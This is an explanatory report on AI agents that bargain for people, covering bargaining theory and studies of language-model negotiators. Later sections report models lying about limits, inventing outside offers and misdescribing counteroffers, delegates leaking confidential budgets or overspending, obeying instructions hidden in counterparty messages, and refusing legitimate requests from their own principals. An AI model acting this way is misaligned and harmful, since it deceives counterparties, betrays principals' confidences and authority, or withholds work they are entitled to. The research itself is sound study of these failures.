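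The delegate's within-range regret matters even if no user ever finds a better report, because the honest principal under the spending cap still loses the $4.32 that reporting $380 would recover. If only some users find the better report, they get better deals than honest or less experienced users. The objection is a reason to expect fewer false reports, but it doesn't justify leaving the delegate as it is.

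Providers can test for the problem as Dube did, by giving a delegate made-up cases in which they know the principal's value, trying many reports and checking whether any does better than the truth. Calculating within-range regret exactly can be impractical when there are very many possible reports, but Dube shows that a sample can give a reliable estimate. The provider has to repeat the test as the model changes, because an update that alters how the delegate bids can also alter which report is best. The test covers only actions the delegate can be led to take, so it should also include cheaper offers from sellers that have no connection with the provider.

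## What misreporting does to bargaining between delegates

Even when delegates are loyal and know the true limits of the people they represent, the buyer's delegate normally offers less than the buyer would pay, and the seller's delegate asks for more than the owner would accept. As a result, some bicycles go unsold even though the buyers value them more than the owners do.

### How shading destroys trades

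In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied how far two self-interested bargainers would move their sealed prices from what they would really pay or accept. The bargainers trade only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, at a price halfway between the two.

Suppose the buyer's limit *v* and the seller's limit *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and both sides know this. There is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, in which

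buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + $8.33

seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + $25

A buyer with a limit of $70 does best by bidding $55. Raising the bid by $1 would win over another 1.5% of sellers, and each of those deals would leave the buyer about $15 better off, for an average gain of 22.5 cents. But it would also add 50 cents to the price in the 45% of cases where $55 is already enough, which costs 22.5 cents on average and cancels out the gain.

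If this buyer meets a seller with a limit of $50, the seller asks $58.33, so they make no deal and lose a $20 surplus. The bicycle buyer with a $60 limit and the owner with a $40 limit would also fail to trade, because the buyer would offer $48.33 and the owner would ask $51.67.

Under these strategies, the bid covers the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least $25. About 44% of the worthwhile trades therefore fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the share of surplus lost is smaller. The average surplus is $14.06 (9/64 of $100), which is 84% of the possible $16.67 (1/6 of $100).

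If everyone were honest, each side would gain $8.33 on average instead of $7.03. But a side that is honest when the other isn't gains less than it would by misreporting. For example, a buyer willing to pay up to $70 gains $7.59 on average by bidding $70 against sellers who overstate their minimum, compared with $10.13 by bidding $55.

With practice, people seem to bargain much as the theory predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports that individual buyers' bids and sellers' asks agreed well with the equilibrium over 50 rounds of bargaining.

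### Why no procedure saves every trade

A designer might hope to find a better procedure than this auction. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that none can produce every worthwhile trade if

- each side's value is private and independent of the other's
- the ranges of possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile
- taking part is voluntary, so nobody joins expecting to lose
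- no outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling as well as auctions. If someone knew how each side would haggle for every possible limit, they could collect honest reports and do the haggling for both sides, with the same results. Haggling therefore can't do better than the best procedure based on honest reports. For values spread evenly from $0 to $100, no procedure can achieve more than 84%, which Chatterjee and Samuelson's auction already reaches.

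*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof that builds on the same principle as the second-price auction. The buyer's own report can't set the price, so the buyer, who would pay up to $60, should pay the lowest report that would still have bought the bicycle, which is the owner's $40. By the same reasoning, the owner should receive the highest price they could have asked and still sold it, which is the buyer's $60. The owner would then receive $20 more than the buyer pays, and somebody has to supply the difference.

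On average the shortfall equals the whole expected surplus, $16.67. The organiser can't cover it by charging everyone an entry fee, because a buyer who puts almost no value on the bicycle expects to gain almost nothing and would refuse to pay. Charging only keen buyers would fail too, because they would pretend not to be keen. A different payment rule doesn't help, because any procedure that makes honesty best and produces every worthwhile trade must give a keen buyer the same expected gain over a reluctant one, and likewise for sellers.

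### Faster and cleverer delegates

The theorem also covers bargaining over many rounds, at least when both sides discount later gains at the same rate, so software can't avoid the loss just by exchanging offers faster than people can. With many rounds, the loss may come from delay rather than failed deals. A buyer who claims to value the bicycle at only $45 can make the claim believable by turning down a price that a $60 buyer would be reluctant to refuse. If another round takes a fraction of a second and has no other drawback, a refusal is very weak evidence that the buyer's value is low.

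More intelligent delegates would still lose trades, because the theory predicts this even when both sides bargain perfectly. A cleverer delegate may make fewer mistakes or get a better price from a weaker one.

The theoretical ceiling on how often bargainers trade applies when each does the best they can for themselves. Agents that concede more than they need to can exceed it, which may explain an early result that seems to contradict the theory. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain without knowing each other's limits. The copies traded about 92% of the time, while the ceiling in related models was about 74%. But the principals of agents that concede too much would have a reason to replace them with tougher ones.

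Proposals that do avoid the theorem each give up one of its premises:

| Proposal | Premise it gives up | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A platform pays the shortfall | No outside money | Two colluding traders could report $100 and $0 and collect $100 |
| Each side pays $8.33 before learning its own value | Freedom to leave after learning it | A buyer who turns out to value the bicycle at $10 expects to gain only 50 cents |
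| Trade at a fixed price when every possible buyer values the good more than every possible seller | Overlapping ranges | Somebody has to know this beforehand |
| Use the link between the two sides' values | Independent values | There may be no such link |
| Delegates prove their limits to each other | Private information | They can still disagree about how to divide the surplus |

The outcome also depends on how ownership is divided. If two partners share the bicycle and one is to buy the other out, Ausubel and colleagues report that the partner who values it more can always end up with it, provided neither owns more than 78.9%. A partner who could end up as either buyer or seller has less reason to overstate or understate its value. The theorem also covers only one buyer and one seller, and the loss shrinks quickly in markets with many of each.

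The result can be worse when values are not private. Suppose only the owner knows the bicycle's condition. It is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the owner, and it is always worth 50% more to the buyer. If the buyer offers $60, only owners who value their bicycles at $60 or less will sell. Those bicycles are worth $30 on average to their owners, and therefore $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. The buyer would also lose money on average at any other price above $0, so nothing sells, even though every trade would have been worthwhile. No incentive-compatible bargaining procedure can do better here.

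### Honest delegates and false briefs

A platform that supplies both delegates could program them to reveal truthfully the limits their principals give them and set the price halfway between them. The delegates would then be honest, but the principals would be playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's auction through them. The $70 buyer should report a limit of $55 and the $50 seller should report $58.33, so the trade fails as before.

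In Dube's terms, this delegate has a within-range regret of $2.53 for the $70 buyer, the difference between $10.13 and $7.59 before rounding. A loyal delegate would do the shading itself and have no such regret, but the same trades would still fail because there would be just as much shading.

The worst case is when both the principal and the delegate shade. Suppose the $70 buyer says $55. The delegate takes this as the true limit, applies the bidding formula again, and bids $45. The $50 seller says $58.33, and the seller's delegate asks for $63.89. If everyone does this, a trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $62.50, and the two sides get 32% of the possible surplus.

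### A false limit as a commitment

Even if the delegate already bargains as well as possible, a false limit can influence the other side, as the false production cost did in Kolumbus and Nisan's example. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that weakness in bargaining is often strength. A buyer who cannot pay more than $45 may get a better price than one who can, and a buyer who could pay more can imitate the first by sending an agent with a limit it can't exceed.

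Suppose the bicycle is worth $60 to the buyer and $40 to the owner. Each gives a delegate either the true limit or a false one that the delegate cannot change, and the delegates set the price halfway between the two limits they were given.

| | Owner's limit is $40 (true) | Owner's limit is $55 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's limit is $60 (true) | Price $50; each gains $10 | Price $57.50; buyer gains $2.50, owner $17.50 |
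| Buyer's limit is $45 (false) | Price $42.50; buyer gains $17.50, owner $2.50 | No deal |

A delegate gains more by giving a false limit if the other side is honest. But if the owner has already committed to a false limit of $55, the buyer does better to give the true limit of $60 and gain $2.50 than to lose the deal. Whoever commits first therefore has the advantage. If neither can go first, there is an equilibrium in which each gives the false limit three-quarters of the time. They then fail to trade 56% of the time, and each gains $4.38 on average, less than half of what each would gain if both were honest.

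The advantage depends on the owner knowing about the $45 limit and believing it is final. If the owner's side can't see the limit, it can't respond to it, and the buyer does at least as well by giving a loyal delegate the true $60. Commitment is difficult for most AI delegates because the other side can't read their instructions and the principal can rewrite them in seconds. A payment service that refused to release more than $45 would be more convincing, if the owner believed the buyer had no other way to pay.

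### Pretending to be bolder or more patient

A principal can also misstate how they feel about risk or delay. The mathematician John Nash proposed dividing a surplus so that the product of the two sides' utility gains is as large as possible. Under this rule, a person who dislikes risk gets less. Suppose two people are dividing $20. One values money in proportion to its amount, while the other dislikes risk and has utility equal to the square root of the amount. The first gets $13.33 and the second gets $6.67. If the second person pretends to value money as the first does, each gets $10.

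Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two people divide a single good, each should claim to be as little averse to risk as the rules allow, whatever the other does, and the result is an equal split. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the game to several goods, where people can also lie about which goods they prefer. Unlike false limits, false attitudes to risk don't prevent the trade in the $20 example, because both people still prefer any share to nothing.

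With an AI delegate, a principal can go further and make the false preference govern how the agent acts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this using patience as the preference. A buyer who knew whether demand for a product was high or low negotiated a supply contract with a seller who didn't. The prompt told each agent how much both sides' gains would shrink with every round of delay. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10% of the value each round, and one with a factor of 0.4 loses 60%.

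Patience was the strongest influence on how the agents divided the surplus. Buyers got 70.9% of it when their discount factor was 0.9 and the sellers' was 0.4, and 40.2% when these were reversed. The equilibrium shares would have been about 91% and 13%, so the agents responded in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyers' shares, but their design explains only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total.

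The discount factor in the prompt doesn't have to match what delay costs the principal. When sellers' true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for them on average when the prompt gave it as 0.9. But exaggerating patience isn't always best, since five of the nine models did better for buyers whose true factor was 0.9 when the prompt gave a lower one. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

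The prompted factor was also visible to the other agent, which had no reason to doubt it, so it worked as a commitment. A buyer who only claims to be patient may not be believed. Liang and Xu didn't let both principals choose their factors strategically, but negotiations in which both agents had a factor of 0.9 took the longest, averaging 3.39 rounds compared with 2.63 to 3.09 for the other combinations. If both principals exaggerate their patience, they may take longer to reach a similar deal.

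### How models compare with the theory

Liang and Xu found that, across nine models, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. A deal was always worthwhile in this experiment and both sides could work that out, so the high success rate doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite.

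Buyers with high demand also bluffed, posing as buyers with low demand in 13.8% of their turns in a typical negotiation, according to a coding of the agents' reasoning. The theory predicts that they should sometimes do this to get a lower price. But they bluffed least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the theory predicts, so the models seem to bluff for the right purpose without identifying when it would help.

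Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that revealing everyone's limits can reduce the surplus from trade, even though it removes the private information that might cause lost trades. In their auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and the rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. When agents knew only their own limit and how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible surplus. When they knew everyone's exact limits, it achieved 64.1%. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed.

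The rules still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the bids no longer reached the asking prices. A buyer's agent that knows the owner would accept $40 may bid $43, while the owner's agent, knowing the buyer would pay $60, asks for $57. In theory, if both sides submit one price at the same time, almost any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium, and so can no deal. Agents that know each other's limits therefore still don't know which division to expect.

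Repeated offers give delegates a chance to recover from a bad start. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then made measured concessions, which gave it both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. A model that conceded quickly got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals. A buyer with a $60 limit can therefore open at $42 without much danger if they are willing to raise their offer, but they will lose the bicycle if they still refuse to go above $48 at the end.

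The coloured-chip game, in which players have several chances to trade, gives similar evidence. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and older language models with a program that calculated the most profitable offer at each turn. The other players often rejected the program's offers, but groups of these programs still achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% and groups of people achieved 59%.

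In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over groceries and told only one side the other's exact limit. With all five models, the informed side got less of the surplus, although the usual theory predicts that it should get more. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, uninformed buyers got 70% of the surplus and uninformed sellers got 68%.

The uninformed agents usually opened with a price the other side could not have accepted, and the informed agents made concessions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's idea about commitment, because not knowing the other side's limit worked like committing to a tough position. Each model played only against itself, so a tougher opponent might have used the information better.

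### Withholding a limit and lying about it

A buyer who would pay $60 can open at $42 and decline to name a limit. This is shading but not lying, because the buyer hasn't claimed that they won't pay more. Saying "I can't go above $45" would be a lie. Many statements fall between the two. For example, a buyer who has seen one similar bicycle at $45 and ten at $58 might say, "Similar bicycles sell for $45."

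Lying carries an extra risk because the other side may believe the lie. Suppose the owner has a firm offer of $48 from a neighbour. If the buyer falsely says $45 is the limit, the owner may sell to the neighbour without asking the buyer for more, and the buyer misses a bicycle they could have had for $49. If the buyer had declined to name a limit, the owner would have had a reason to ask them for more than $48.

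Some trades would still fail if lies were banned. In the sealed-price auction, the buyer who would pay up to $70 says nothing false by bidding $55, yet still loses the deal with the seller who would accept $50. Delegates can keep their limits secret and still agree, at least when a deal is clearly possible. Liu, Gu and Song (2026), in *AgenticPay*, instructed agents to keep their limits confidential, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 still closed a deal in all 111 tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, closed a deal in 51% of them.

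Models sometimes mislead the other side about their limits instead of just withholding them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another language model rate how truthfully agents described their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even to their own disadvantage. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding without lying. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. In one case, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a fair price. In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller lied by naming a minimum about $1 above its real one. How often models lie outright is uncertain, because a second judge rated more statements as outright lies.

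Agents also misdescribe their offers and alternatives. Erdogan and colleagues describe a GPT-5.1 agent that called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented outside offers, GPT-o4-mini most of all. An agent that invents a $55 offer is giving a false limit and a false reason for it, which are harder to take back than an ambitious opening price.

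Training can make misreporting worse even when nobody intends it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its own profit. As a seller, it got higher prices, but its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. One version pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. When the researchers trained the same model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and the total surplus fell by up to 14 percentage points.

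## How a counterparty learns the price or talks the delegate out of it

Shading helps a buyer only while the seller doesn't know how much the buyer would really pay. In the bicycle example, the buyer's delegate can fail to protect the $60 limit in three ways:

- It can tell the owner, for example by writing "my client could go to $60".
- It can reveal the limit through its behaviour, for example by raising its offers in ever smaller steps as it nears $60.
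- It can give way under pressure, by agreeing to $59 or even $66 because the owner threatens to sell to someone else.

Revealing a price limit and being talked into exceeding it need different remedies. A payment system that blocks anything above $60 prevents a purchase at $66, but it doesn't stop the delegate from telling the seller that the limit is $60.

### What a seller's estimate costs the buyer

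Suppose the owner can estimate the buyer's limit to within $5 and considers every value from $55 to $65 equally likely. The owner's best final price is then $55, which the buyer is certain to accept, earning the owner $15 above the $40 minimum. Asking $56 would earn $16 if the buyer accepted, but the buyer would accept only nine times in ten, for an average of $14.40.

The buyer with a $60 limit therefore pays $55 and gains $5, instead of the $10 they would gain from an even split at $50. If the owner could estimate the limit more accurately, to within $2, the price would rise to $58 and the buyer would gain only $2.

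An estimate of the buyer's limit can sometimes help the buyer. If the owner thought the limit could be anywhere from $0 to $100 and had to name one final price, the best choice would be $70, and a buyer with a $60 limit would go without. With the estimate, that buyer gets a deal and gains $5. This is one way personalised prices can be lower for most customers, as Dubé and Misra estimated. Leakage does the most harm to buyers who would otherwise have got a good price.

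### Shopping for headphones in character

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much a seller could learn from the conversation alone. A buyer's delegate discussed wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. The shop had five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. Another agent then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It saw any prices that came up in the conversation but not the shop's price list.

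In half of the 720 conversations, the delegate's instructions described the buyer in words and gave no spending limit. One buyer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on home equipment. The researchers had assigned each of the six descriptions a limit, from $50 to $500. In the other half, the instructions gave the limit as a number, told the delegate to keep it strictly confidential, and included nothing else about the buyer.

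| Assigned limit | Average estimate, description | Average estimate, description without money words | Average estimate, secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $520 | $222 |

The estimate rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar of the assigned limit with the descriptions, but by only 21 cents with the secret budgets. The average error was $48 with the descriptions and $92 with the budgets.

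Although the slope was 1.00, only 58% of the estimates from descriptions were within 25% of the limit, and the average estimate for each of the six buyers was too high. A seller who asked for the full estimate would lose many sales, but one who had noticed that the estimates ran high could ask for less.

Alavi and Nozari call the mechanism *role coherence*. A language model asks questions and reacts to prices in ways that fit the person it represents. The student's delegate questioned whether better headphones were worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and didn't object to the $399.99 model.

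The estimates might instead have come from what the delegates said about their buyers. To check, the researchers had another model remove jobs, hobbies, possessions and remarks about the buyer's finances from the transcripts. The slope fell only to 0.93. Removing the money words from the original descriptions, before the delegates went shopping, lowered it more, to 0.85.

### Whether a useful description has to leak

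Alavi and Nozari argue that this leak is a by-product of good service. A delegate needs a description of the person it serves to shop well, and if it follows that description, it will behave differently for different people, which the seller can see. They think telling the delegate to keep secrets can't help, because no single sentence contains the secret.

Some leakage is unavoidable. A delegate that accepts $58 and refuses $62 reveals a lot about the buyer's limit, but one whose decisions didn't depend on the limit would be useless. Even ideal shading can give the limit away. In the equilibrium of the sealed-price auction, only a buyer with a $60 limit bids $48.33, so the bid reveals the limit exactly. This does no harm there because the seller has already named a price. Leakage matters when the seller can still change the price or will deal with the buyer again.

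The experiment is much weaker evidence that a seller can infer real people's limits so accurately. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a price level, then counted an estimate as correct if it matched the level they intended. They didn't ask any students or audiophiles what they would pay. If graduate students' real limits range from $30 to $200, the seller learns what a typical student would pay, which may be far from this student's limit. In the digital-twin studies, demographic facts did little to predict individual answers, and they probably do little to predict individual price limits.

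Their own variations support this reading. They wrote three descriptions for the same $300 limit, and the average estimates varied with the description: $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, so the agent reading the transcripts shared the delegates' assumptions about how students and audiophiles shop.

The 0.93 is less striking given that the edited transcripts still included the products the delegate asked about, its reactions to prices and its final choice. Anyone who picks the $399.99 headphones has shown that they would pay that much, with or without an AI delegate. An owner selling a single bicycle can't learn what a buyer would pay in this way, because the buyer has no other models to choose from.

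The experiment also didn't test whether an instruction could reduce the leak, because only the delegates with budgets were told to keep anything confidential. A delegate with a description could ask every seller the same questions and avoid commenting on prices, which might lower the slope considerably. The results for secret budgets are encouraging, since the average estimate stayed between $111 and $222 whatever the limit, but those delegates knew nothing about what their buyers wanted from headphones.

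Alavi and Nozari propose three remedies and test none of them. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request, but a request for "headphones with strong noise cancellation" may return models the student can't afford. The delegate could present a different kind of buyer in each session, though it might then shop for the wrong person. Or a service could pool many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to an individual. Pooling would stop the seller from building a profile of one buyer, but the seller could still use what it learns during a conversation to set the price.

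### Adding random amounts to the offers

In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) tested a remedy for a narrower leak, in which the pattern of a delegate's offers can reveal its limit. In Rani's example, Alice's delegate can spend up to $3,000 on health insurance and offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking increases suggest that its limit is near $3,000.

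Rani's delegate starts from a fixed schedule of rising offers and adds a random amount, positive or negative, to each. The random amounts start large and get smaller. If an offer would exceed the budget, the delegate cuts it back to the budget.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets from $2,000 to $8,000. Programs trained on the fixed schedule could estimate the budget to within $300, or 5% of that range, about 82% to 83% of the time. With the random amounts, their accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. Adapting a program to the random offers raised its accuracy only slightly, from 32.5% to 34%. The offers still revealed some information about the budget, since always guessing the middle of the range would be right only about 10% of the time.

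The method aims at *differential privacy*, a standard from database research. Applied to bargaining, it requires that two buyers with similar limits be almost equally likely to make any given series of offers. A seller who sees the offers then can't easily tell which of the two buyers made them. A number called *ε* sets how much the probabilities may differ. One buyer's probability can be at most *e*^*ε* times the other's, plus a small allowance. That multiple is about 1.1 when *ε* is 0.1, but about 148 when *ε* is 5, which gives little protection.

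Rani's formula gives a total *ε* of at least 28 for the main experiment. A total that large would allow one buyer to be over a trillion times more likely than the other to make the same offers, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing in that setting. Rani acknowledges that the total can be large and also relies on the measured drop in accuracy.

The proof also assumes that the delegate caps offers at a public ceiling, because offers that keep stopping at the private budget would reveal it. The experiments capped offers at the private budget, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Using a public ceiling would fix this, but the random amounts could then push an offer above the buyer's budget. The last offer on Rani's schedule equals her budget before the random amount is added, so about half of the last offers would be too high.

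In these simulations, privacy reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90.4% and raised the average price from 89% to 90.8% of the budget. The higher price is a loss for the buyer, though Rani counts it as a slight improvement. With a $60 limit, these figures imply that the buyer's average gain per negotiation fell from $6.40 to about $5.00.

Giving up $1.40 would be worthwhile if it prevented a $5 loss. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the programs only watched and never used their estimates to bargain. Random offers also can't hide what a delegate reveals by asking about audiophile features.

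### Stating the limit outright

Delegates often state their principal's limit outright, so the seller doesn't need to infer it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 *open-weight* models (ones anyone can download) negotiate over refunds, bills and private sales against a scripted counterparty. Depending on the model, they stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations but accepted a deal worse than the limit in only 1% to 26%. All but one stated the limit more often than they broke it. Most of the models seem to have treated the limit as a rule about what to accept rather than as something to keep secret.

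Even the best-performing model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, revealed a client's minimum. Representing a customer in a dispute with an internet provider, it asked for a $165 credit and added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The customer got $145, though the threat would have worked as well without the number.

Liu tested the effect of such a sentence on a simple rule-based delegate. Without it, the delegate achieved 70% of the best possible gain. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the delegate gained nothing, because the opposing script then offered exactly the limit and refused to move. Liu designed this as the worst case. Adding the sentence also reduced two language models' results by about 30 percentage points of the possible gain in negotiations that would have ended in a deal either way. A principal probably wouldn't notice the loss, just as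 people in Project Deal didn't notice the worse prices their weaker model got.

Delegates also disclose private information when nobody is trying to extract it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 200 tasks in which groups of three to seven agents try to reach an agreement while each holds private information that affects the outcome. Even when told explicitly what to keep private, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of the private information and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Without those instructions, they leaked 35.1% and 56.0%.

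Most of these leaks were hints, and GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5.0% of the information when it had the instructions. In one task, an official who secretly needed a quick deal told another party about "urgent pressures". In a price negotiation, a hint like that can be nearly as useful as a number. These models are more than a year old, and another language model judged what counted as a leak, so the percentages are only a rough guide to current delegates.

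### Refusing the wrong person

The PrincipalBench benchmark, from Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), tests for both leaks and excessive refusals, because a delegate that refuses to discuss anything will never leak. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills.

The main example is a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The owner tells the delegate in confidence that her minimum is $12,000. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, the delegate discloses that minimum. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the delegate accepts, subject to checking with the owner, even though the offer is below her minimum. It also tells the buyer that she seems motivated to sell, which weakens her position if the haggling continues.

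The benchmark also includes legitimate requests, such as a principal asking for a summary of their own notes, and counts a refusal as a failure. Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20% of tests and GLM-4.6 in 46%. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%.

The three worst models turned down legitimate requests in 67% of tests, compared with 14% for the nine best. A test that counted only leaks would still have ranked them as the most loyal, because they leaked the least, in 3% of tests compared with 12% for the nine best.

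Li and Shi then wrote seven rules for delegates, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims can't be verified and never making an offer equal to the private limit. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%, hardly changed Claude Sonnet's and didn't help the three worst models. When Liu tried the rules on Qwen3.5-9B, the model disclosed and overstepped less, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

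Retraining small models didn't solve the problem either, since no version had both few leaks and few refusals. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural, which is probably too strong, because at least part of it comes from confusion about who is asking, and software can reduce that confusion. Their rules sometimes made a delegate mistake its own principal for the counterparty, and it refused legitimate requests in 9 of 12 test cases. Labelling each message to show who the delegate was talking to cut this to 3 of 12, and they report no increase in leaks.

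Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's experience with much larger models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 to resist adversarial agents and found that the training had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Opus 4.8, which didn't have this training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. That trade-off was between toughness and honesty rather than between leaks and refusals, so it supports only the broader point that making a delegate tougher can have side effects.

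### Giving way

The most obvious way for a delegate to give in is to spend more than its principal allowed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, now old, as buyers of cars, electronics and homes. They went over budget at rates ranging from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. Every breach came with a budget below the retail price. Some of these budgets were even below the seller's cost, so the delegate should have walked away.

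Generous budgets caused different problems. Delegates had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many did when sellers asked early in the conversation. Sellers then set their offers at that amount, sometimes above the list price, and the delegates accepted.

Delegates also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest, which is about $5.40 on a bicycle listed at $60. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a delegate that can spend only $50 can't buy at $55. But Zhu and colleagues also found that delegates with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. In those cases, telling the delegate the larger budget cost the principal money even if the seller never learned it.

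Liu's experiment repeated each negotiation with different tactics, which gives some idea of which kinds of pressure work. False urgency and invented rules had no significant effect on how often delegates got an acceptable deal without breaching a duty to their principal. Asking for private information under a pretext lowered this success rate by 3 percentage points, starting low and conceding slowly lowered it by 7, and refusing to move lowered it by 9.

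Instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages had the largest effect, 12 points, and also raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 points. This is a security flaw rather than persuasion, because the model follows commands in text it should only read.

Breaking the limit is the easiest of these failures to prevent. For the one model Liu tested, a program that checked each binding step removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It did nothing about disclosures, and such a check can't stop a delegate from agreeing to pay $59 for the bicycle when it could have bought it for $50.

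### How well sellers use what they learn

Current language models tend to sell for less than they could. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), three models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers with hidden price limits. They made a sale more than 99% of the time, almost always at their first price. The best model earned an average profit of $6,749 per negotiation, barely more than the $6,572 earned by a program that chose its moves at random. A simple rule that opened high and then lowered its price earned $14,774, although it sold to only 73% of buyers.

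The rule had an advantage because it opened at 2.2 times the list price of the options, and many of Lei's buyers would pay well above list price. The models could have discovered this by trying higher prices, but they rarely did, which left a lot of surplus with the buyers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, examined whether better information would help. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has a model negotiate with a scripted counterparty whose limit, urgency and attitude are hidden. When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time, but they captured only 52% to 69% of the surplus.

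The researchers then gave some agents the correct probabilities for the hidden facts, and others the facts themselves. The probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between the model's usual result and the best possible play for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18% for Grok 4.20. The facts closed essentially the whole gap for both models. In other tests in the same paper, however, leading models closed only a limited part of the gap even when they could see hidden information.

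These results suggest that a seller's agent gains much more when the buyer's delegate states a limit of $60 than when the conversation only suggests a limit between $55 and $65. Even an agent that knows the exact limit may fail to benefit from it, since the informed agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested got the smaller share of the surplus. Outright disclosure therefore looks like a more urgent problem than inference while language models set the prices.

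Sellers don't have to leave pricing to a language model, though. One program can estimate the limit from the conversation, as in the headphone experiment, and another can ask for $5 less. A large shop can check its estimates against thousands of past sales and correct them if they are too high. The softness of today's models therefore gives buyers little protection.

### How much to tell the delegate

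A delegate can serve its principal better if it knows their underlying value, alternatives and tastes. But it can also reveal any of these facts to the seller, or to a provider with interests of its own.

One response is for the principal to tell the delegate a limit below the true one. Suppose the delegate usually buys the bicycle for $50, but in one negotiation in five it reveals the limit it was given, and the owner then holds out for that price. If the principal gives it the true limit of $60, the average gain is $8. If the principal says $55, the average gain is $9, because the principal pays $55 instead of $60 when the limit is revealed.

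But a delegate given the lower figure misses a $3 gain whenever the owner won't accept less than $57. With these numbers, understating the limit benefits the principal only if this happens in fewer than one negotiation in four. A principal whose delegate rarely discloses anything is better off giving it the true limit.

Another response is to keep the limit from the model that talks to the owner. A separate program could hold the $60 limit and tell the model only whether it may make or accept a particular offer. The model couldn't disclose a number it had never seen, and nobody could persuade it to exceed the limit. Planning concessions would be harder, however, and the model could still infer something about the limit from each refusal and reveal it. Liu's experiment didn't test this idea, because a checking program enforced the limit but the model's instructions still included it.

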